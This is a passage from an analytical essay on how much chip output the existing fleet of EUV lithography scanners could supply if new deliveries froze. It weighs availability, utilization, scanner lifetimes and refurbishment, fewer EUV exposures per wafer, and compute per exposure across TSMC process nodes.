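Raising availability from 90% to 95% across a Low-NA fleet of about 350 machines would add as much output as 19 more scanners running at 90%. By comparison, ASML plans to build about 85 in 2027. High-NA machines have more room to improve, but Van Gerven counts only ten in operation, and raising all of them from 84% to 93% would add the output of about one scanner.

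Better availability raises a fab's dependable output more than its average output. Turkot presented an Intel simulation of a 50-scanner fleet that drew each machine's state at random 10,000 times. Even with availability on target, the output Intel could count on with 99.7% confidence was more than 20% below what the tools could produce, partly because of worn collectors.

Higher availability can raise the number of scanners a fab can count on by more than it raises the average number working. If a fab has 50 scanners that fail independently and are each available 90% of the time, an average of 45 are working, and three standard deviations below that is about 39. At 95% availability, the average is 47.5 and the low figure is about 43. The low figure rises by 11%, twice the gain in the average. A fab that has fewer days with many scanners down can plan closer to its limit, so some of the benefit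 of availability may show up as higher utilization.

### Utilization in the downturn and the shortage

Idle time used to reduce output far more than repairs did. A customer's 3400B averaged just over 1,000 wafers a day for six weeks in 2018, according to Fomenkov. Its rating of 125 wafers per hour, at 20 mJ/cm², allows 3,000 a day. At 75% availability, downtime would account for only 750 of the roughly 2,000 wafers lost each day. The other 1,250 or so would be due to idle time, experiments, higher doses and dirty collectors.

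The whole fleet looked much the same in 2022. If availability was 90%, scanners made only 31% of their rated output during their uptime. High doses explain part of the gap. If every layer had needed 60 mJ/cm², a dose that would cut a 3600D to 65% of its rated speed, utilization would have been about 48%, or 58% excluding the scanners delivered that year, many of which were still starting up. Even on these generous assumptions, low utilization lost several times as much output as downtime did.

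Weak demand then reduced utilization. TSMC's fabs had been full since the pandemic boom, but Patel and Wong (2023) estimate in *TSMC's Heroic Assumption* that its 7 nanometre lines ran at about 83% of capacity in the last quarter of 2022, below 70% in the next quarter and below 60% in the one after. They put N5 at around 88%. TSMC (2023) did not give these figures, but told investors that lower utilization, caused by the chip cycle, would hurt its margins that year.

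N5 is a better guide to EUV use than N7, because TSMC made much of its 7 nanometre output with DUV alone. Fab utilization is the number of wafers made as a share of the number the fab could make, so it differs from scanner utilization. A scanner that is busy for 80% of its uptime in a full fab would be busy for about 70% in a fab running at 88% of capacity. In early 2023, exposure passes per scanner were about 17% below the 2022 average, which is consistent with a decline of roughly this size.

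Demand had recovered by 2026. ASML's chief executive said on a call transcribed by 業績會第一現場 that many memory makers had sold out for the rest of the year by April, and that he also expected shortages of advanced processors to last beyond 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that customers expect demand to exceed supply through at least 2028. Chipmakers have little reason to leave working scanners idle in such a market, so utilization is almost certainly well above its 2023 level, though this inference is based on demand rather than measured scanner hours.

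An energy-saving programme gives a rough idea of how long scanners in a busy fleet sit idle. TSMC (2025) cut the power its EUV scanners draw by 44% when production allows, and estimates from a pilot in one fab that this saves 8% of a scanner's yearly energy. If a scanner otherwise draws constant power, it must spend about 18% of the year in the low-power state. If all of that time is standby and availability is 90%, utilization is at most 80%. Utilization could be higher if some of the 18% is downtime.

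Raising utilization from 80% to 90% would increase output by 12.5%, more than perfect availability could. If the shortage has already pushed utilization to 90%, a further rise to 95% would add 5.6%. A forecast for a delivery freeze that begins in 2027 should therefore exclude the recovery in utilization from 2023, because most of it has probably already happened.

Fabs cannot keep scanners fully utilized, even when demand is unlimited. Wafers arrive at a scanner in irregular batches, and a machine with no spare capacity develops a queue that never clears. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and processing times, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the average processing time, where u is utilization. The wait rises from 4 times the processing time at 80% utilization to 9 times at 90% and 19 times at 95%. A wafer that needs 20 EUV passes would join such a queue 20 times.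 Fabs schedule wafers much more efficiently than this random model assumes, and in a shortage they may accept slower delivery in exchange for more output, but the wait still grows steeply as utilization nears 100%.

### When the scanner is not the bottleneck

Some standby time occurs because other machines process wafers more slowly than the scanner, regardless of demand or scheduling. Suppose a scanner processes 220 wafers per hour and is available 90% of the time, so it could average 198 per hour. If the etching machines that take its wafers can handle only 150 per hour, the scanner's utilization is 76% (150/198).

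| Change | Scanner could average | Actual output | Scanner utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 198 per hour | 150 per hour | 76% |
| Scanner upgraded to 230 wafers per hour | 207 | 150 | 72% |
| Availability raised to 95% | 209 | 150 | 72% |
| 20% more etching capacity | 198 | 180 | 91% |

The scanner upgrade and the repair programme both meet their goals but do not increase wafer output. The same happens if inspection is the slow step and the fab holds wafers until it has measured them.

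An EUV scanner costs much more than the machines around it, so chipmakers normally buy enough of those machines to keep the scanner busy, though a fab that is short of space may have too few. If only EUV deliveries stopped, chipmakers could still buy more etching and inspection tools, so the hours that scanners lose waiting for other machines are among the easier ones to recover.

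## How long EUV scanners last

If deliveries stopped, the world's EUV fleet would shrink as some scanners broke beyond repair and owners scrapped others. Output per remaining scanner would then have to rise to keep total output constant. The yearly rate of loss is uncertain because chipmakers have used EUV in volume production for less than ten years.

### Physical, economic and accounting life

A scanner's physical life is how long engineers can keep it working to specification. Its economic life ends when the owner would do better to replace or sell it, which can happen while it still meets specification. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner depreciates it.

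The end of a scanner's depreciation is not a sign that it is about to leave the fab. Suppose a chipmaker depreciates a $200 million scanner over five years. The charge is $40 million a year, or about $29 per pass if the machine makes 1.39 million passes a year. In the sixth year the charge ends, but the scanner prints wafers just as it did before.

ASML (2025) assumes that each machine lasts 20 years when it estimates the emissions from its products in use. The company bases this figure partly on its service contracts and the lifetimes it has observed, but cautions that EUV systems are too new to have much history. It also plans to sell service and upgrades for DUV and EUV machines over more than 20 years.

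### The record of older scanners

At the end of 2025, 95% of the systems that ASML had sold in the previous 30 years were still active. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023) reports about the same share at the end of 2022, when more than 5,000 machines were in use. If ASML had sold the same number every year, the average machine would be 15 years old, and 95% survival would mean losing about 0.35% of machines a year. Sales have grown, so the average machine is probably younger and the loss rate somewhat higher, at about 0.5% a year if the average age is ten.

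The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes many young machines. ASML sold 680 new lithography systems in 2024 and 2025 alone, and hardly any of those can have worn out. The company also expects to stop reporting the figure.

The PAS 5500, a DUV family that ASML launched in 1991, is a better test because all of its machines are old. By Powers's count, about 1,800 of them, or 95%, are still in use, and ASML guarantees service until at least 2035. *Three decades of PAS 5500* (Hofman, 2021) describes one that the memory maker Micron bought in the 1990s for the most critical layers of its chips. It later went to a second owner. ASML then refurbished it, upgraded it to a newer model and sold it to a third company, which uses it to make chips for virtual reality.

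Hofman says that leading-edge chipmakers typically use a new scanner for 10 to 15 years, moving it to less critical layers as newer machines arrive, and then sell it to a maker of simpler chips. On that schedule, the first NXE:3400Bs would begin to leave leading-edge fabs around 2028. If a freeze began in 2027, their owners would have to decide whether to sell them knowing they could no longer buy replacements.

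EUV scanners may not last as long as DUV ones, because tin from their light sources hits the collector and their mirrors are exposed to hydrogen and intense light in a vacuum. Age in years also understates how much work a scanner has left to do. The illustrative machine, at 1.39 million passes a year, would make about 28 million in 20 years, while one that had averaged 600,000 a year since 2018 would have made fewer than 5 million by now.

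### What happened to the first EUV scanners

The earliest EUV scanners were used at the leading edge only briefly, mainly because better ones replaced them. ASML shipped its first two, called alpha demo tools, to imec and to a university research centre in Albany, New York (ASML, 2006). They were still the main machines for testing EUV processes when the next model, the NXE:3100, reached its first chipmaker (Wagner, Bacelar and colleagues, *EUV lithography at chipmakers has started*, 2011).

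imec used its alpha tool from 2006 to 2011, a 3100 from 2011 to 2015 and an NXE:3300 from July 2015, according to SemiWiki. The 3100 processed wafers about 20 times as fast as the alpha tool under comparable conditions, Nanowerk (2011) reported. A research centre would replace a machine that slow even if it worked perfectly, so these careers of four or five years say little about physical life. It is also unclear whether imec scrapped the old machines, returned them or kept parts of them.

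There is little sign of a second-hand market for EUV scanners. One online listing, Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN NXE:3400B*, offers a used machine but lists its age and operating status as unknown. The listing is weak evidence that an owner wanted to sell, and it doesn't show that anyone bought the machine. In 2023, Powers wrote that ASML had so far refurbished only DUV scanners, though it had designed its EUV machines to be easy to refurbish later. ASML's *Refurbished systems* still lists only DUV families.

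No production EUV scanner (a 3400B or later) is publicly known to have reached the end of its physical life. The oldest are only about eight years old, so we would expect this whether they last 12 years or 20.

### Parts that wear and parts that stay

Engineers already routinely replace the parts of an EUV scanner that wear fastest. Fabs swap collectors after months and droplet generators after weeks. Technicians can also replace laser amplifiers, pumps, the source vessel and the electronics. ASML builds the wafer stages, whose motors, cables and sensors move all day, as part of a separate module. Even the first models could be fitted with new precision parts in the field. Sensors that imec made for NXE:3100s already at customers' sites improved the machines' overlay.

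The projection optics, made by the German company Zeiss, are much harder to replace. The mirrors must keep their shape and positions to a fraction of a nanometre, and a new set would take months to make and align. Mirrors can also lose reflectivity. If each of the roughly ten mirrors between the source and the wafer fell from 67% to 66% reflectivity, 14% less light would reach the wafer, and a 3800E would slow from 220 to about 203 wafers per hour at the standard dose. A clean collector would not restore that lost speed. A stronger source could make up for the lost light, but it could not correct a mirror that had lost its shape.

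The frame hardly wears, but the optics and stages depend on it for alignment. Replacing it would mean taking most of the scanner apart. An owner would probably replace a frame only after an accident.

A scanner also needs spare parts long after its model has left production. ASML maintains the supply of more than 2,000 service parts for its DUV families. It harvests some from machines that customers have shut down, finds equivalents for others and makes a final bulk purchase when a supplier is about to stop production. If none of these works, it redesigns the part. Electronic parts are the hardest to keep supplying because their technology changes fastest.

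Manufacturers can also lose the knowledge needed to maintain old scanners. In its programme to extend the life of the PAS 5500, ASML has had to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer components as experienced engineers retired. EUV scanners also need specialists in the laser, vacuum system, optics and control software.

A freeze could bring the spare-parts problem forward for EUV. At first, suppliers would have unused capacity, and Zeiss could switch from making optics for new scanners to making spares. But after a few years, some suppliers might close production lines that depended on demand from new scanners. Chipmakers would have to pay to keep those lines open or stockpile parts before they closed. Makers of light-source parts would be safer, because installed scanners continually use up collectors and droplet generators.

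If ASML stopped servicing scanners, the fleet would shrink much faster than wear alone would shrink it. Droplet generators last only about a month, so a scanner would stop once its owner ran out of spares. The attrition estimates below assume that ASML keeps supplying parts, engineers and software to every owner.

### How fast a frozen fleet would shrink

If a fleet loses the same share of its scanners every year, the arithmetic is simple:

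**Share left after n years = (1 − yearly loss)ⁿ**

**Yearly growth in output per scanner needed to offset the loss = 1 ÷ (1 − yearly loss) − 1**

The table applies both formulas to a fleet of 350 Low-NA scanners. The first row uses the upper estimate from ASML's whole installed base.

| Yearly loss | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Scanners lost in 10 years | Growth needed each year | Total growth needed over 10 years |
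|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 17 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 33 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 92 | 3.1% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 140 | 5.3% | 67% |

Field upgrades have probably raised the fleet's total rated speed by about 4% a year since 2023. If that pace continued, output would grow by 3.0% a year with annual scanner losses of 1% and by 0.9% with losses of 3%, but would fall by 1.2% a year with losses of 5%. A single retrofit that made every scanner 29% faster, as a 1,000 W source might do for a 3800E, would offset losses of 1% a year for 25 years, 3% for about eight years or 5% for five.

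Capacity would fall by a somewhat smaller percentage than the number of scanners, because owners would give up their slowest machines first. By the earlier estimate, about 85 scanners are 3400Bs and 3400Cs. These are nearly a quarter of the fleet but supply a little under a fifth of its rated throughput, if every machine has its fastest known upgrade.

Assuming constant losses is also a simplification, since old machines fail more often than new ones. If every scanner lasted exactly 20 years, a fleet frozen at the start of 2027 would lose almost nothing for its first decade. ASML had shipped only 27 scanners by the end of 2018, so at most 27 would be gone by the end of 2038. More than half of the fleet would be gone by the end of 2042, and the last machines would stop in 2046. If every scanner lasted exactly 15 years, 127 scanners, or 36% of the fleet, would be gone by the end of 2036.

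For the first ten years of a freeze, the most reasonable estimate of EUV scanner losses seems to be 1% a year or less. A 1% rate is at least twice what the DUV record suggests, which leaves some margin for the harsher conditions inside EUV machines. Losses of 3% a year would require either much shorter physical lives than ASML assumes or a serious shortage of parts. Losses of 5% are hard to explain unless owners retire machines that still work, and a freeze would remove most of their reasons for doing so.

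### Why owners would keep old scanners

A fab that is short of cleanroom space can have good reason to replace a working scanner today, because a 3800E at 230 wafers per hour produces 44% more than an upgraded 3400C at 160. Under a freeze, the owner could no longer buy the 3800E, so removing the 3400C would only leave an empty space. The owner would have reason to keep the old machine for as long as its output was worth more than the cost of its power, parts, staff and floor space.

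New scanners cost roughly $0.8 million to $1.2 million for each wafer per hour of throughput. At that price, an older machine that processes 160 wafers per hour is worth about $130 million to $190 million, minus a discount for its shorter remaining life and poorer precision. A refurbishment that cost $50 million (an illustrative price) and added ten years of life would therefore look attractive. If a freeze on new deliveries raised the value of each wafer, owners could justify paying far more.

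ASML would have to learn to refurbish EUV scanners in useful numbers. It refurbished and sold 27 DUV machines in 2025 and has refurbished more than 600 in total. Losing 5% of a fleet of 350 would mean 17 or 18 scanners in the first year, which is a manageable number, although each would take much more work than a PAS 5500. ASML has put few resources into extending system lifetimes so far. By its lower estimate, the core work takes the equivalent of about 20 full-time employees, out of more than 44,000.

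Some scanners would lose the precision needed for the newest chips before they stopped working. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B* lists an overlay (alignment error between two layers) of 2 nanometres when different machines print the layers. The specification improved to 1.5 nanometres for the 3400C and 1.1 for the 3600D (ASML, 2023). If a process allows a total error of 3 nanometres, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, a 3400B leaves 2.2 nanometres for all other errors and a 3600D leaves 2.8.

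Fabs can work around part of this difference. If the same 3400B prints both layers with the wafer on the same stage, its overlay improves to 1.4 nanometres, though wafers may then have to wait for that machine. A fab can also use older scanners for the less critical EUV layers and newer ones for the rest, or move an old scanner to a process with looser requirements. The 3400B was originally designed to make 7 and 5 nanometre chips, and chipmakers are still adding capacity at 5 nanometres.

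Newer Low-NA scanners are unlikely to become obsolete soon. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has confirmed it will not use High-NA for its 1.6 and 1.4 nanometre nodes, so it will still need Low-NA machines at the leading edge. A freeze on deliveries would give owners a reason to sell scanners they could not fully use, because busier chipmakers would pay well for them. These sales would not add scanners to the world fleet, and each move would take a machine out of production for months.

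### A scanner rebuilt one module at a time

Under a long freeze, replacing parts could blur the distinction between an old scanner and a new one. Suppose a chipmaker owns a 3600D. In the first year it replaces the source vessel and droplet generator, and two years later the drive laser. ASML then develops a way to fit the 3800E's bottom module, which has faster stages, and later the electronics and projection optics. Ten years after the first replacement, only the main frame and the serial number are original, and the machine works like a 3800E.

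Since 2009, ASML has built every "new" PAS 5500 around a core bought back from an earlier owner, Hofman reports. It sometimes converts a machine to a different wavelength, which requires different optics. ASML still includes machines reused as "the recycled heart of a new system" in its count of surviving machines. The PAS 5500's high survival rate therefore depends partly on what counts as the same machine.

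Whether upgrades count as new scanner deliveries could matter a great deal for EUV. If ASML upgraded all of the roughly 137 3600Ds to the equivalent of 3800Es at 230 wafers per hour, it would add as much rated throughput as 27 new 3800Es without delivering a complete scanner. This assumes the old machines had already reached 185 wafers per hour. If they started at 160, the gain would equal 42 new machines.

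A serial number is a poor test of whether a scanner is new, since an owner could keep the number and replace everything else. A limit on the share of parts replaced would treat a worn-out scanner restored to its original speed the same as one that became 44% faster, and it would be hard to apply to work spread over ten years.

The projection optics offer a clearer test, because each scanner needs exactly one set and few other parts are as hard to obtain. If a new set replaces one that leaves service for good, the number of working scanners stays the same, however many other parts have changed. But if ASML fits the old set to a spare frame with the modules it removed earlier, two scanners can run instead of one. The second counts as a new machine, even if all its parts are old. This test measures only the number of scanners, so a cap would need a separate rule for rebuilds that make them faster.

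## Fewer EUV exposures per wafer

A chipmaker with a fixed set of scanners can also make more wafers by exposing each wafer fewer times. If a process drops from 20 EUV exposures per wafer to 18, the same scanners can supply 11% more wafers. Chipmakers can cut exposures without moving to a new process node, though they usually give up some density, time or yield.

### Layers and passes

An EUV layer is one level of the chip's pattern that a fab prints with EUV light. Whether a single exposure can print the whole layer depends mainly on the pitch, the distance between the centres of adjacent lines. *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) puts the smallest printable pitch at about 30 to 32 nanometres for a single Low-NA exposure and 21 to 23 for double patterning.

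In double patterning, the fab splits one layer's pattern between two masks so that the features on each are further apart. It exposes and etches the first half, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then exposes and etches the second half. The layer therefore takes two exposures, and each expose-and-etch cycle can involve dozens of steps. Published counts of "layers" are often counts of exposures, so a double-patterned layer may be counted as two.

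Passes also vary in how much scanner time they take. Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023), in *ASML Dilemma*, point out that each half of a double-patterned layer has coarser features, so it needs a lower dose than a single fine exposure would. On the earlier estimate for a 3800E, two passes at 30 mJ/cm² take 33 seconds and one pass at 60 mJ/cm² takes 25, so halving the passes would save only a quarter of the time. A single exposure at about 90 mJ/cm² would take as long as the two passes and save no time.

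Chipmakers have four main ways to cut passes, with different costs.

| Method | Density | Process steps and cycle time | Defects | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed spacing | Slightly lower | Fewer steps, shorter cycle | Usually fewer | New chip layouts and masks |
| Pattern shaping | Little change | One added etch replaces a whole patterning cycle | Fewer bridges, some risk of distorted shapes | New masks for the affected layers |
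| DUV multiple patterning | Same or lower | Many more steps, longer cycle | More chances for misalignment | New masks and stricter layout rules |
| High-NA single exposure | Little change | Fewer steps, shorter cycle | Similar yield in early results | New masks, and stitching for large chips |

### From N3B to N3E

TSMC's 3 nanometre generation is the best-known example of relaxed spacing. Its first version, N3B, entered volume production at the end of 2022, and N3E followed about a year later. *TSMC 3nm FinFlex + Self-Aligned Contacts, Intel EMIB 3 + Foveros Direct* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reports TSMC's statement that three critical layers that needed EUV double patterning on N3B need only one exposure on N3E. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) estimates that EUV exposures per wafer fell from about 25 to about 19. The same scanners could therefore process about 32% more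 wafers (25 ÷ 19 = 1.32).

That estimate depends on how one reads TSMC's statement. Changing three layers from two exposures to one would remove three passes, for a gain of 14%. WikiChip Fuse counts six removed passes because it assumes that each "layer" includes both the lines and the vias, the vertical connections between levels of wiring. *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* (Shilov, 2023) also gives 25 and 19, crediting the investment bank China Renaissance and the research firm SemiAnalysis, but these estimates may not be independent.

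Higher doses would also reduce the gain. A contributor to a SemiWiki discussion thinks the three layers moved to high-dose single exposures. If the six new exposures needed 45 mJ/cm² and all the others needed 30, the scanners could process 22% more wafers instead of 32%. At 60 mJ/cm², the gain would be 13%.

Shilov writes that N3E uses no EUV double patterning, while Byrne, in *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node*, says only that it has fewer double-patterned EUV layers. Byrne's version seems more likely, because N3E's tightest metal lines have a pitch of 23 nanometres, well below the limit for a single EUV exposure. TSMC may therefore still be able to remove a few exposures.

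N3E is only slightly less dense than N3B. TSMC says N3E fits 1.6 times as much logic into a given area as N5, compared with 1.7 times for N3B. The same logic takes about 6% more area on N3E, so 32% more wafers would yield about 24% more chips. The N3E figure already includes the effect of FinFlex, which mixes taller and shorter circuit cells. James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, says FinFlex recovered some of the lost density.

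Using fewer EUV exposures did not lower yield. TSMC's Kevin Zhang said N3E would have better yield than N3B and be less complex, and AnandTech's *TSMC* later reported that N3E's defect density matched that of N5 at the same age. The main burden on customers was redesign. Chen notes in *Wikichip Fuse* that N3E's layout rules are so different that N3B designs cannot be migrated to it directly. A company with an N3B chip had to lay it out again and buy new masks to move to N3E.

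A forecast that assumes EUV scanner deliveries freeze in 2027 should not count the gain from N3E's fewer EUV exposures again. N3 became more widely adopted only with N3E, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, so most N3 customers already benefit from the lower exposure count.

Newer processes have some of the same savings built in. TSMC prints the first metal layer of N2 with one EUV exposure and one etch, which saves several EUV masks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024). On its 18A process, Intel moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, leaving more room for signals on the front. Intel (2026) claims this can save as much as 44% of the masks and 42% of the process steps at two of the lowest signal layers. Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* reports that those layers can use a pitch of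 32 nanometres, which is about the limit for a single exposure. The design needs extra metal layers on the back, which a fab could not add to an older process without largely redesigning it.

### Pattern shaping

Some layers need a second exposure only because the ends of two lines must sit very close together. The first mask prints the lines, and the second cuts a narrow gap between their ends. In 2023, Applied Materials, an American chip equipment maker, launched Sculpta, a machine that can sometimes replace the second exposure.

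The fab prints the lines with a wider gap, then Sculpta directs a ribbon of plasma at the wafer at an angle. The plasma removes material mainly at the ends of each opening, so the openings grow longer and the gap between them shrinks. Applied says they grow 20 times as much in length as in width. The wrong beam angle can leave sloping walls or let one structure shade another.

Applied claimed that Sculpta could halve EUV use on some layers. Applied estimated that an extra EUV patterning cycle costs about $70 per wafer to run, plus $350 million for equipment in a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, and that Sculpta would save $50 of the running cost and $250 million of the equipment cost. Patel, Cozma and Ahmad thought it could eventually reduce EUV demand by $4.5 billion a year, or about 26 scanners at their quoted price of $170 million each.

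But shaping can't create more lines. A layer that needs double patterning because its lines are too close together side by side still needs two exposures. Removing two passes from a 20-pass process seems a more realistic example than halving the total.

Evidence that chipmakers have adopted Sculpta comes mostly from Applied Materials and its customers. At launch, Applied said chipmakers had selected the tool for several steps in high-volume production. In February 2024, it said it was working with all leading-edge logic chipmakers, and that they were also using Sculpta to remove bridge defects, where leftover material affects neighbouring features. At an industry panel described by Applied Materials (2026), Intel engineer Curtis Ward cited Sculpta as a way to tighten the gaps between line ends and reduce variation. These statements are evidence that chipmakers use Sculpta in production, but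 none gives the number of EUV passes removed.

### Going back to DUV

Chipmakers could also print some EUV layers with immersion DUV scanners, a technique they know from before EUV was ready. TSMC introduced EUV on up to four layers of its second 7 nanometre generation to reduce DUV multiple patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*.

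In one method, the fab prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines. The film left from the two sides of each line forms two new lines, which halves the pitch. The SemiWiki contributor says this method can reach a pitch of about 38 nanometres, though not for every pattern. Repeating it would halve the pitch again. But the process makes long parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them into useful shapes, and each added exposure must align with the others.

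The coarsest EUV layers would be the easiest to move off EUV. They probably also need the lowest doses, so moving them would free less scanner time per layer than moving finer ones.

Moving EUV layers to DUV would add a lot of work for the DUV scanners. Patel estimated on a podcast that a 3 nanometre wafer has 20 EUV layers and 50 DUV layers. If each takes one exposure, moving four EUV layers to DUV would let the EUV scanners process 25% more wafers. If each of those four layers then needed three or four DUV exposures, the number of DUV exposures per wafer would rise by 24 to 32%. With 25% more wafers as well, total DUV exposures would rise by 55 to 65%.

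Chipmakers could still buy more immersion scanners. A blog post, Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026), puts ASML's immersion capacity at 130 systems in 2026 and about 169 in 2027. The fabs would also need more etching and deposition machines, and space for all of them.

### High-NA scanners already in place

High-NA scanners can print some patterns in one exposure instead of the several that Low-NA scanners need. Patel and Koch report that, on one metal layer, Intel used a single High-NA exposure to replace three Low-NA exposures and more than 40 process steps. IBM found that this kind of Low-NA process takes roughly twice as many steps as the High-NA version, so the net saving is probably about 20 steps. On a contact-hole layer, Intel's early High-NA yield was similar to that of Low-NA multiple patterning.

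IBM also estimated that a High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a Low-NA one, so it saves money only if it replaces at least three Low-NA exposures. Under a freeze, a chipmaker that already owned a High-NA scanner would mostly care about freeing time on its Low-NA scanners, so replacing even two exposures could be worthwhile.

Intel has begun doing this in production. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel had qualified certain 18A layers on both types of scanner, with matching yields, and was shipping some PC processors made this way. Intel's foundry chief, Naga Chandrasekaran, said the option gave customers more output from Intel's existing tools.

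The installed High-NA fleet is too small to add much capacity worldwide. Live in the Future gives the speed of a High-NA scanner as 175 wafers per hour, compared with 230 for the best Low-NA machines. If every High-NA exposure replaced three Low-NA ones, and doses and uptime were equal, one High-NA scanner would free the capacity of about 2.3 Low-NA scanners. Ten would free about 23, or 6 to 7% of a fleet of 350. The real gain would be smaller, because High-NA uptime is still lower and many of these machines are used for research.

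Large AI chips are also harder to print with High-NA EUV. A High-NA field is half the size of a Low-NA one, so a chip that fills a Low-NA field needs two exposures stitched together. Intel and ASML say their alignment is good enough to avoid any penalty, but Patel and Koch doubt that all chip designers will accept stitching. Larger masks would remove the need for stitching but require changes to the scanner, and they are unlikely before the early 2030s. Some metal layers may also need pattern shaping, because a single High-NA exposure can leave too wide a gap between line ends.

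### How scarcity would change the choice

Chipmakers have been increasing the number of EUV exposures per wafer. WikiChip Fuse estimates that the number of EUV layers tripled between TSMC's first EUV process and N5, then rose by nearly 80% with N3B. DRAM makers are adding EUV layers too. They do this when one EUV exposure costs less than the several DUV exposures and etches it replaces.

That advantage depends on the cost of each pass. Patel and Koch note that early EUV sources were too weak to compete with DUV quadruple patterning at 7 nanometres. A freeze on new scanner deliveries would make EUV passes scarce again.

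Applied's figures give a rough idea of how much the economics could change. If the $350 million of equipment lasts five years, it adds about $58 per wafer to the $70 running cost, so an EUV patterning cycle costs about $130. If an extra 3 nanometre wafer brings in $10,000 more than it costs to make, that is $500 for each of its 20 passes. Four DUV cycles would cost about as much even if each were as expensive as an EUV cycle, and they should be cheaper. Under these assumptions, quadruple patterning would be worth considering on layers where nobody would choose it today.

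Yield and floor space would probably stop chipmakers from going much further. In the example with four layers moved to DUV, losing 20% of the good chips would cancel the gain. The work would also take time. N3E arrived about a year after N3B, and customers then had to redesign their chips. Together, the four methods could plausibly cut a 20-pass process to 16 or 17 passes over five years. That would add 18 to 25% to wafer output, or about 3 to 5% a year, before accounting for any loss of density or increase in dose.

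DRAM could offer a larger percentage gain because it starts with fewer EUV passes. By Patel's podcast figures, a DRAM wafer needs about five, so removing one would let the same scanners process 25% more wafers. According to Patel, Koch and Graphein, Micron was still making the world's densest DRAM without EUV in December 2023, while Samsung had fallen behind after adopting it too early. Micron has since adopted EUV, and newer DRAM may be harder to make without it.

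If DRAM makers stopped using EUV, the number of EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of AI chips would fall from about 2 million to 1.15 million. In principle, the world's scanners could then support 74% more AI compute. But the freed scanners would be in memory fabs, and most of that gain would require moving them to processor fabs or converting the memory fabs to make processors.

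## Which process node gives the most AI compute per EUV exposure

A chipmaker that could not buy more scanners would gain from a newer process node only if computing power per wafer rose faster than the number of EUV exposures per wafer. Both rose by similar proportions from TSMC's 5 nanometre node to its 3 nanometre node. A 7 nanometre processor can be made without EUV, but it uses more electricity for the same work.

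### Four ways to rank a node

If yield is the same on every node, then:

**Compute per pass = chips per wafer × performance per chip ÷ exposure passes per wafer**

Compute per wafer leaves out the last term and matters most to a fab short of floor space or etching machines. Chip buyers care about compute per dollar, and data centre operators with limited power care about compute per watt.

These measures can rank the same two nodes differently. *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) puts the price of an N3E wafer about 35% above that of an N5 wafer, while a typical chip becomes only 30% denser. With the 12% speed gain that TSMC promised for its 3 nanometre generation, N3E gives about 8% more compute per dollar than N5. If the chip runs at N5 speed, it uses 27% less power, which means 37% more compute per watt. N2 offers at least a third more compute per watt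 than N3E, but if its wafers cost 50% more, according to Live in the Future, it gives about 14% less compute per dollar.

The comparison below moves one unchanged design from node to node, because chips already on sale differ in design as well as node. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel says that Nvidia's 7 nanometre A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit calculations per second and the 3 nanometre Rubin about 5,000 trillion. Much of that increase comes from design. Hopper and Blackwell, two generations in between, share a process node, yet Patel estimates that Blackwell is about 20 times as fast at running certain large language models at a fixed response speed.

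### Passes, density, speed and power

TSMC does not publish exactly how many EUV layers its processes use. For N5, AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* gives up to 14, and the percentage increases that WikiChip Fuse calculates for N3B and N3E both imply 14. WikiChip Fuse also says that N5 has three times as many EUV layers as TSMC's first EUV process. Tom's Hardware reports up to four layers for that process, which would give 12 for N5. The source closest to TSMC, a summary of the company's N5 paper by the chip design software company Cadence, gives a less exact figure of over 10 EUV layers, each replacing at least four masks.

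The usual estimate of 19 exposures for N3E depends on TSMC having removed six exposures from N3B rather than three. Patel and Ahmad name six layers that went from several exposures to one (the contacts, two via layers and three metal layers), which supports the estimate of 19.

The evidence for N2 is much weaker. Live in the Future gives 20 to 22 passes without a source. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) gives a rise at Samsung, reportedly from 20 at its 3 nanometre node to the high twenties at 2 nanometres. The same 30% increase at TSMC would mean about 25. WikiChip Fuse expected a modest rise, and TSMC prints N2's first metal layer in a single exposure, so the lower end of this range seems more likely.

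| Process | EUV passes per wafer | Logic density (million transistors per mm²) | Memory cell (µm²) | Speed at equal power (N5 = 1) | Power at equal speed (N5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7, without EUV | 0 | 91 | Not found | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| N5 | 12–14 | 138 | 0.021 | 1 | 1 |
| N4P | 12–14, perhaps fewer | 147 | 0.021 | 1.06 or more | 0.78 |
| N3E | 19 | 216 | 0.021 | 1.12 | 0.73 |
| N2 | 20–25 | About 15% above N3E | 0.0175 | 1.23–1.29 | 0.51–0.55 |

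Logic means the circuits that calculate. The memory cell is the smallest unit of SRAM, the fast memory on the chip. N4P is a refined version of N5 with slightly smaller logic cells. The N2 figures come from a SemiWiki forum post about TSMC's disclosures.

Most of the speed and power figures are TSMC's own claims, and the company has overstated density before. It announced that N5 would fit 84% more logic into a given area than N7, but Patel and Ahmad put the real gain at about 52%. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains how to check such a claim using the height of a standard cell and the distance between transistor gates, called the gate pitch. N7 has a cell height of 240 nanometres and a gate pitch of 57 nanometres, while N5 has 210 and 51. Those reductions alone increase density by 28%. Most of the rest of the gain comes from a layout technique that makes the cells narrower.

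### One accelerator on five processes

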